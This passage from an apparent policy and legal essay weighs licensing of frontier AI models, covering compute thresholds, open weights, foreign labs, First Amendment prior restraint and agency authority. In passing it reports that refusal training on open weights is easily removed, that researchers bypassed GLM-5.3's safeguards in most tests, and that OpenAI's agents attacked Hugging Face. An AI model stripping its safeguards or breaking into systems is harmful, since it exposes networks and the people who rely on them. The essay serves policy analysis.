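| Operations needed today | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10²⁷ | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |

The estimate uses models released up to 2023, so it may be out of date, but newer figures from Epoch roughly agree with it. GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many, and scored higher on Epoch's index of general capability. The computation needed to match GPT-4 therefore halved every eight months, or somewhat faster, since DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

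Comparing other pairs of models gives extreme results. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4 from six months earlier, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training computation. Epoch labels its computation figure for Grok 4 speculative, and a comparison between two companies' models also reflects how inefficiently one of them trained. A developer can also save computation by training on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

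The threshold already misses some capable models. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If licenses were required only above 10²⁶ operations, an American company could train an equally good model without one. Such a model would also fall just below the 10²⁵ threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill.

Congress could keep lowering the threshold, but the agency would then have to watch many more companies. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, the 750-chip run described above would cost about $7 million. Thousands of businesses could afford that, and nearly all of them would be training something harmless. Computation will probably remain a good way to find the developers at the frontier, since they spend as much as they can, but it's a poor way to find those a few years behind, who may have models that once needed a license.

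### Open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of its ability to keep a license condition. Suppose the agency licenses Porter's model on condition that it refuse to break into computers. After the developer publishes the weights, a stranger downloads them and trains the refusals away. Neither has violated the license, because the model refused when the developer released it and the stranger never agreed to the condition.

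Anyone who has a model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute.

The Chinese company Z.ai was fairly careful in releasing GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It first gave access to selected partners and worked on the safeguards. An AI governance researcher quoted in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* believed no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety before.

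Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and repeat the tests.

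Current federal policy does very little about open-weight models, which, unlike closed ones, can't be withdrawn after release. The Biden administration's export controls on model weights, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, applied only to closed models, and the November rule rescinded them. The White House's voluntary reviews don't cover open models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

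### Whether licensing would end open release

Licensing would probably rule out open-weight release at the top tier. A license holder has to monitor its system, report incidents and shut the system down when ordered, and a publisher of open weights can do none of this for other people's copies. Its safety case would also have to assume that somebody will remove every safeguard. The publisher could then make only an inability argument, which is that the model can't cause serious harm even without safeguards, and models in the top tier are too capable for that to hold.

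This would be a real loss. AISI lists several benefits of open weights: organizations can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires the weights. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, to help defend itself. (Publishers may also argue that a ban restricts speech, which is a matter for the courts.)

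One reply is to require a license only for models above a threshold of dangerous capabilities, which would leave most open models unaffected at first. But if the threshold stays fixed, the best open models will reach it within months of the best closed ones, so this mostly postpones the ban. The agency could raise the threshold as defenses improve, which would let developers release open models with a capability once it was no longer very dangerous.

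Another option is to delay publication. While Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model, trusted partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for a similar effort. A delay also has to be long enough for people to install the fixes. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Delay helps much less with biological weapons, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be fixed the way software flaws can.

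Congress could also require hosts, meaning the sites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run models for customers, to refuse any unlicensed top-tier model. That would stop most businesses from using one, but determined people would still find a copy. In 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network. The hardware needed to run a large model is a modest obstacle. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware requirement brutal, but a criminal group could rent a suitable server.

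I would combine the capability threshold with a delay and treat the duties on hosts as a backup, because hosts can act only after a model has been published.

### Foreign developers

An American agency can require foreign companies to get a license before selling in the United States, but it can't fine a company in Beijing that has no American business. The European Union already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that put models on its market, and requires many of them to appoint a representative there. An American license requirement would give foreign developers that want American customers a reason to apply, but not those that just publish their weights for free.

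A rule for hosting companies would reach more of these models. American companies such as Fireworks and Together run Chinese open models on their own servers, and Congress could require them to apply for the license, just as car importers have to show that foreign cars meet American standards. A host would know less about a model than the developer does, but it could test the model, monitor the people using it and stop running it.

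Attackers abroad would keep their copies of these models under such a rule, which would also hurt many Americans who use them for ordinary work. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese lab from publishing, and it has started to consider doing so. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export licenses for the weights and core technology of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or rank among the world's top ten. Companies already have to register such exports while the ministries decide. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the size threshold and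 none estimated to exceed the computation threshold.

ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models in China's draft AI export rules are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The draft isn't a safety license, and it's unclear whether posting weights online would count as an export. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the rules would not restrict online access to the models. They would also exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish quickly.

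Still, if the two countries agreed to ban open release above some level of capability, the draft would give Beijing a legal way to enforce the ban. Compliance would be unusually easy to check because each government would know within hours if a company in the other country published a model's weights, whereas secret training is hard to detect. But the two countries would have to agree on how to measure capability, and other countries with capable labs would have to join.

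### How much time a domestic license buys

Without an international agreement, an American licensing requirement delays a dangerous capability only until somebody abroad publishes a model that has it. The time open models take to match closed ones is a rough estimate of that delay.

| Estimate | Models | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, January to May | General capability | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
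| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026, as National Law Review reports it | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General capability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Suppose the agency refuses to license a model on March 1 because it can break into bank networks. If open models lag by four months, a comparable one will appear in about July, and if they lag by seven, in October. The banks could fix a good deal of software in that time if the agency let them use the refused model to look for flaws, but they couldn't replace an old computer system.

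The true gap may be longer. For its main figure, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better, which favors open models. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading labs don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

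AISI's range has its own problems. The four months come from short hacking exercises, and the seven from a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in that attack than a closed model released seven months before it, so the range understates V4-Pro's lag. The simulated network also had nobody defending it. And AISI tested only hacking, so its figures can't be used to predict when an open model will be able to help somebody make a biological weapon.

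A bigger problem is that these estimates describe a world without licenses. If Chinese labs depend on distilling American models, keeping a model off the market would slow them down too, and they would take more than four months to catch up. If they mostly make progress on their own, they would keep working while American companies waited for a decision, and a 60-day review would use up half of a four-month lead. Nobody can tell from past release dates which is closer to the truth.

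The gap limits what a license can do about people misusing a capability that will soon be free to download. License conditions on internal testing could still help prevent accidents inside American companies, such as the Hugging Face breach, regardless of what Chinese labs publish.

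## Whether licensing is a prior restraint on speech

An American developer that wanted to publish its model's weights but was refused a license would probably argue in court that the refusal was censorship. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, which is a government bar on speech before it occurs. A company libeled in an AI agent's email can sue after the email is sent, whereas a licensing requirement would stop the agent from sending any email until an official approved its model.

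Suspicion of prior restraints is older than the United States. England licensed printers until 1695, and in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court described preventing prior restraints as the main purpose of the constitutional guarantee of press freedom. A prior restraint also does more damage than later punishment, because the public never receives the speech and so can't judge whether the official was right to stop it.

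The presumption against prior restraints can be overcome. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids someone from publishing particular information, and to impose one, the government has to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The Nixon administration couldn't show that in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. An administrative prior restraint is a permit system, which courts may allow if its procedures are good enough. They expect a court to treat licensing AI models as an administrative restraint and probably uphold it, but to treat the classification of AI research as a classic restraint.

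### What Freedman v. Maryland requires

Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's Board of Censors. The state admitted that the film would have passed, but convicted him for skipping the review. In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may require exhibitors to submit films in advance only if the law includes three safeguards.

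1. The censor has to prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.
2. Within a short period that the law specifies, the censor must either issue a license or go to court. Until a judge decides, the censor can only keep things as they are.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law had none of them. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed with it had to sue. In the one case with a reported timetable, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. The state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, which suggests that the board was refusing films it had no right to refuse. Most exhibitors wouldn't pay for six months of litigation over one film, so the board's decision was usually final.

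The U.S. Supreme Court has kept to these requirements. In 1968 it rejected a Chicago film ordinance that provided for a quick hearing but not a quick decision. In 1975 it applied the same three safeguards to a city that had refused to let the musical *Hair* use its theater. A licensing system can still meet these requirements. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, Maryland rewrote its law to comply and continued censoring films until 1981.

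The first safeguard puts the burden of proof on the government, which conflicts with the safety case, where the developer bears it. Applying *Freedman* in full would therefore turn approval before release into something close to a power to block release, with a short waiting period.

Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best of the bills in circulation, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it stopped a model. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary of Commerce and sets an expiration for orders, but the developer would have to sue.

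### Why discretion is a defect in itself

A fast procedure doesn't help if the official can refuse for any reason. Maryland's board approved films that were "moral and proper", a phrase that could exclude almost anything. A person can challenge a law like this without applying for a license, because part of the harm is that applicants change what they say to please the official. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor set whatever terms he thought necessary for newspaper racks on city sidewalks. The newspaper didn't have to prove that the mayor had abused this power, because an editor might criticize him less to keep the racks.

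AI developers have a recent reason to worry that officials could use licensing to punish speech. In August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the Trump administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Officials had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lin found that they wanted to "make a public example" of the company. Their public statements revealed their motive, but with a broad licensing power they could have refused to license the company's next model over a vague safety concern without saying anything in public.

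The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 drew a similar complaint. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), a free-speech newsletter, called the order "a prior restraint or a licensing system" and objected that the public knew neither the threat nor the legal authority. The newsletter campaigns against speech restrictions, but its objection is close to the Court's own concern in *Freedman*. (A customer's lawsuit over the order argues that the models are informational materials, a category that sanctions law exempts.)

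### Code and weights

Whether *Freedman* applies depends on what the license restrains, which could be the publication of code or weights, the running of a service, the text a model produces, or an agent's actions.

Publishers of weights usually rely on cases from the 1990s about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an export license. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, reasoning that cryptographers used source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other. The court did not extend its ruling to object code, the version that only machines read. It later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before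 the rehearing, so *Bernstein* binds no court today.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea in it.

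Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than any of these programs, because people don't write them and can't read them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* notes that leading experts needed months of work and a lot of computation just to start interpreting a medium-sized model. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, similarly treats weights as mainly instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to the object code in *Bernstein*. They think training algorithms are different, because engineers write them in ordinary programming languages, discuss them, and learn them in graduate courses. A licensing law should therefore not cover papers or training code.

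Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that a language model is "pure speech" because of how developers make it and what they make it from. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) gives this some support. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed, which drug salespeople read to plan what to tell those doctors. The Supreme Court struck the law down and said that creating and sharing information counts as speech. Model weights are information too, but hardly anyone reads them for the information in them except researchers who study how models work. A scientist who shares a small model with colleagues for that purpose would have a much better case than a company releasing a product.

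No court has settled whether licensing AI before deployment is a prior restraint on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. That seems prudent, since a deadline for the agency's decision and a right to go to court would burden the agency little, and a court could strike down the whole law if it lacked them.

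### Services and what they produce

A company that runs a chatbot can claim that it is more like a publisher than a manufacturer. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that choosing what goes into a feed can be an expressive act, like editing. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, applies this reasoning to AI firms, which choose training data, set a model's goals and design its guardrails.

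In her concurring opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company uses an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool determines which posts are hateful. The developer of a general-purpose model is even less involved in choosing each sentence the model writes.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is more encouraging for a regulator. All nine justices upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and accepted the government's concern about China collecting data on 170 million American users as a justification unrelated to what anyone said on the app. So a law can threaten a huge speech platform and still survive if the danger it addresses doesn't come from the speech. But the Court stressed that its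 ruling was narrow, and the case involved a foreign adversary, which Porter's developer is not.

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's text is speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. The judge said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the words were speech, though she let the company raise its users' First Amendment rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

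Two rulings on AI laws followed in 2026. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that makes developers post a summary of their training data, covering twelve topics. Elon Musk's company xAI argued that the state was trying to influence its models' opinions. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that the judge found nothing in the law's text to suggest this. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which helps customers choose between products and gets less protection. The ruling makes a licensing agency's demand for information easier to defend than its power to refuse a license. Such a demand is much like California's disclosure requirement, but California lets developers sell their models after they disclose.

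The other case is about a Minnesota law against using AI to turn pictures of real people into sexual images. In September a trial judge let the state enforce it, calling the constitutional issues "complex" and leaving them for later (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*). On October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis paused enforcement in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) thinks the appeal may settle what an AI company has to know or intend before a state can punish it. That question concerns liability, so the ruling may not help much with licenses.

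### Volokh, Lemley and Henderson against Salib

Law professors disagree about whether a model's output is anybody's speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are inclined to think the First Amendment protects it. In their article in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, they accept that a program has no rights of its own. They say the rights belong partly to its makers and, more importantly, to its users, who want to read what it writes and use it in their own work.

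The best precedent for opponents of licensing is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because Americans had a right to receive the material, whatever rights its foreign senders had. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain tariffs has much the same interest in receiving an answer.

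Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because nobody communicates through them. Neither the developer nor the user knows what the model will write, and the model has no rights. According to Lawfare, others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy emphasize that no human knows the content of a model's output when the model produces it, and David Atkinson and his co-authors emphasize that models don't intend to communicate anything.

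The best reply to Volokh and his co-authors is that *Lamont* still involved a speaker with something to say, the foreign official who wrote the pamphlets. Mark and Scher note that the crash of a falling tree doesn't become speech when somebody hears it. If a listener's interest were enough, the First Amendment would cover anything people find informative, such as a thermometer reading.

The best reply to Salib is that his view, which treats output as nobody's speech, seems to let a state forbid chatbots to criticize the governor. Lawfare's article on safety laws takes a position close to Salib's, but agrees that courts would be right to strike down a ban on AI systems criticizing the government. It's hard to explain why they would be right without giving a good deal of weight to the reader's interests, as Volokh and his co-authors want. Salib's argument is also weaker when a person has edited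 an AI draft and sent it under their own name.

Courts will probably settle between these positions, protecting most output for the sake of users while treating the model as a tool. Volokh's position also leaves room for regulation, because he writes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that AI output remains subject to the established exceptions, such as defamation.

### An agent's actions

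The Supreme Court held in *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949) that the First Amendment doesn't protect words that are an integral part of a crime. When Porter guesses a carrier's password, it sends text to a website, but this is conduct, like a burglar typing a stolen code into a door lock. Paying an invoice, deleting a file and copying a model's weights onto another computer are also conduct.

Not everything an agent does is conduct in this sense. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical inventor who tells an agent to campaign against politicians who want to regulate AI. The agent picks the targets, writes thousands of attack messages, tests which ones spread, and posts them. In the hypothetical, a state then bans autonomous AI electioneering. Although the agent acts with very little human input, the state is trying to stop political messages. A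 legislature therefore can't avoid the First Amendment just by describing the activity it regulates as "autonomous."

### Two draft clauses

Suppose Congress is considering two grounds for refusing a license. Under the first, the agency would have to refuse if a system's outputs may mislead the public. Under the second, it would have to refuse if its tests show that an agent can break into protected computers without human help.

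A court would first choose how strictly to examine each clause. A clause that doesn't restrict speech only has to be a reasonable way of pursuing a legitimate aim (rational basis). One that restricts speech incidentally, for reasons unrelated to the message, gets intermediate scrutiny. One that depends on what somebody says gets strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, according to AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*.

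| Level of scrutiny | What the government must show | Outputs may mislead the public | Agent can break into computers unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A legitimate aim and a reasonable connection to it | Probably survives | Survives |
| Intermediate | An important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and no much greater burden on speech than that interest needs | Probably fails, because the interest is in the message itself | Probably survives |
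| Strict | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means | Almost certainly fails | Uncertain, because a narrower condition might do |

The clause on misleading outputs would probably get strict scrutiny, because an official would have to judge whether the text is true. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority refused to treat false statements as unprotected just because they were false. The government also has milder remedies for misleading text, including labels, corrections and fraud suits.

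An agency that could refuse a license to any model that "may mislead" would impose a worse restraint than the film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland*. Maryland's censors watched each film before refusing it, but the agency would refuse a model because of text it had not yet produced, and would block all its accurate text as well. Because "may mislead" describes every model ever released, the official deciding on licenses would also have as much discretion as the mayor who decided on permits for newspaper racks in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer*.

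Minnesota's law against deepfakes meant to influence elections is still in force, but this is weak support for the clause. An appeals court left the law in place in February 2026 because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

To test the clause on intrusions, by contrast, the agency gives the agent a practice network and records whether it gets in. What the agent writes, if anything, doesn't affect the result. A court might decide that this doesn't regulate speech at all. If it did see an effect on speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*. Lawfare compares safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires during a dry year, which is constitutional even though it also prevents protesters from burning an effigy.

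The difference also affects procedure. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city requiring permits for large gatherings in its parks didn't need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the permits had nothing to do with what people planned to say. The city did not have to start a lawsuit or carry the burden of proof in court, but it still needed clear standards and a decision that a court could review. If judges treated an AI license the same way, the agency could keep the rule that the developer must prove its agent is safe. But *Thomas* was about parks, and a court might decide that a national permit for a tool people use to write and read is more like a license for a printing press.

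### Where the distinction gets difficult

Even the intrusion clause could stop too much speech. If Porter's model fails the test and the agency refuses it altogether, nobody can use the model to draft a letter or ask about an election. A developer would argue that the agency could have refused only the agent and approved the same model as a chatbot without tools. The drafters should probably write that option into the clause, since it protects the law in court and leaves customers with a chatbot they can use. The option won't work for published weights, because any user can add the tools.

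Officials' motives are also a problem, because officials can apply a neutral test selectively, for example by testing one company's agent on an easy network and another's on a hard one. According to Lawfare, a court would strike down regulations that rejected every application unread or deliberately set standards too high for anyone to meet. Subtler favoritism would be difficult to prove if the tests were secret, as some have to be.

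The hardest case is one where the agency refuses to license a model because it gives users clear instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The danger is physical and enormous, but it comes from the content of the text, and a person has to read the text and act on it. According to Lawfare, courts would probably allow such a rule, since they already permit restrictions on speech that is integral to a crime or gives material help to foreign terrorists. However, courts have usually applied those exceptions to people who acted with knowledge or intent, and a model's state of mind is at best unclear.

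The nearest precedent is inconclusive. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether it could suppress technical instructions. Most of the 2026 bills cover biological weapons as well as hacking. Congress could put the two in separate clauses, so that each would stand if a court struck down the other.

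## What Congress must decide and what an agency may

A licensing clause that satisfies the First Amendment still needs an agency to apply it, and an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. A developer denied a license could make three arguments, each based on a different doctrine: that Congress gave away too much of its own power, that Congress never gave the agency this power, or that the agency misread the statute.

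### How much Congress must settle itself

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to hand that power over. The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine leniently. Since 1928 it has asked only whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has struck down just two laws for lacking one, both in 1935.

The Court came close to a stricter rule in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the attorney general decide how a new sex-offender registry would apply to about half a million people convicted before it existed. The Court upheld the law 5–3, but Justice Samuel Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority wanted to. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. He would have limited agencies mostly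 to finding facts and filling in the details of a policy that Congress had chosen.

That majority has not formed. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund, paid for by phone companies, that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much to collect. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3, with Roberts in the majority. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the FCC may collect only what is "sufficient" for the programs Congress described, which sets a minimum and a maximum, and that Congress didn't have to write a dollar limit. A licensing law could therefore omit exact numbers if a judge could still tell when the agency had exceeded its authority.

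In the same case, the Court accepted the FCC's reliance on a private company to estimate how much money the fund needs, because the company only advises and the FCC decides. An AI agency could use licensed assessors in the same way. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators are legally riskier, because they would write binding rules for their customers and penalize violations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. An agency could reduce that risk by approving each private regulator's rules before they took effect.

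### Powers too large for an old statute

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). A section of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction." The Obama administration had relied on this phrase to justify shifting electricity generation across the country from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held 6–3 that a vague phrase in a seldom-used section could not justify such a large change, especially as Congress had repeatedly declined to enact something similar.

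The 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, shows that the major questions doctrine has less support than the vote in *West Virginia* suggests. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court ruled against him 6–3. Roberts wrote that nobody had read the law that way before, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). But only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of his opinion on major questions, so that part is not precedent, as Dorsey & Whitney's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update* explains. Kagan and two other justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

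The FTC can stop "unfair" business practices. If it announced that releasing an autonomous model without its approval was unfair, it would be basing a national licensing system for one of the country's largest industries on a word Congress wrote into the law in the 1930s. Roberts's group would probably object that the question was too big for an agency to decide on its own, and Kagan's group that "unfair" doesn't cover releasing a model without approval.

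Congress could largely resolve both objections by passing a new law that bars anyone from deploying a top-tier system without a license. The objections would return if the agency claimed powers Congress had not clearly given it, such as licensing spelling checkers or denying a safe developer a license because of its prices.

### Judges read the statute for themselves

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

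In *Loper Bright*, Congress had let a federal agency put observers on fishing boats, and the agency made the owners of herring boats pay the observers' wages. The owners argued that the statute didn't authorize the charge. A licensing law that put government inspectors inside AI laboratories without settling who pays them would invite a similar lawsuit.

If Congress requires a new license review after a "substantial modification" without defining the term or letting an agency define it, a judge could decide whether the small software firm's fine-tuning of Porter counts, and the agency's opinion would be only advice. But *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to let an agency define a term. If the law covers substantial modifications "as the commission defines them by rule," a judge would mostly check that the definition was reasonable and that the commission had explained it.

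Judges still defer to agencies on facts. Whether Porter broke into the practice network is a factual question, so a court would usually accept the examiners' finding if they had decent evidence for it.

### The legal basis of the June 2026 export order

The export order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest the US government has come to using an old statute to license AI models. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreign nationals either model without a license, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

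Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, informs a single company that it now needs a license. BIS doesn't have to write a general rule or invite public comment. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two sources of authority in the letter. One is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries. The order also covered Canadian programmers, which makes that regulation an odd basis for it.

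The other is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The statute calls for several agencies to identify those technologies together, with public comment. In the letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. BIS's head later said no interagency review had been necessary. Commerce's best argument is the word "interim," since a control that had to wait for public comments would be useless in an emergency.

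It is even less clear that Anthropic was exporting anything. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order could have targeted the model's weights, its answers, or its use over the internet.

Model weights are the easiest item to defend as controlled technology. But they stay on the developer's servers, so the only foreigners with access to them are employees who handle them.

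Rozenshtein suggests that the models' answers might also qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, including some hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the two models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

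That leaves use over the internet, which most customers lost. Someone who uses Fable 5 this way sees its answers but not its weights. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. They were still on the bureau's website in June. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release.

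Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers, so access is almost as good as a copy. The Harvard essay points to a similar problem with ordinary software, where an expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. The deemed-export rule still doesn't cover that version, so it is a poor basis for prohibiting access to AI because of a similar risk.

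Dilyn Loveless, a partner at an export law firm, finds the government's case persuasive. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a possible export first and settle the technical facts later. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it rests on the disputed premise that customers were receiving an export.

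The order was therefore probably valid for employees with access to the weights but probably invalid for ordinary customers. The government most needed it to cover customers, because the reported danger was that they could get past the safeguards.

Before *Loper Bright*, BIS could have asked a judge to defer to its new reading of "export." Now the judge would decide what the word means. An agency's long-held view tends to be more persuasive than a recent change, so the old advisory opinions would count against BIS.

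A challenger could also raise the major questions doctrine. According to Reason (2026), Roberts wrote in the tariff case that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and can apply even when foreign affairs are involved. But he had only three votes for this view, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh had pointed out in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The government would also stress that it restricted two models for less than three weeks. A judge might instead consider how much power the government was claiming. Mayer Brown warns that the government's reasoning could cover any AI cloud product with foreign users or foreign staff.

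### The bill that would fill the gap

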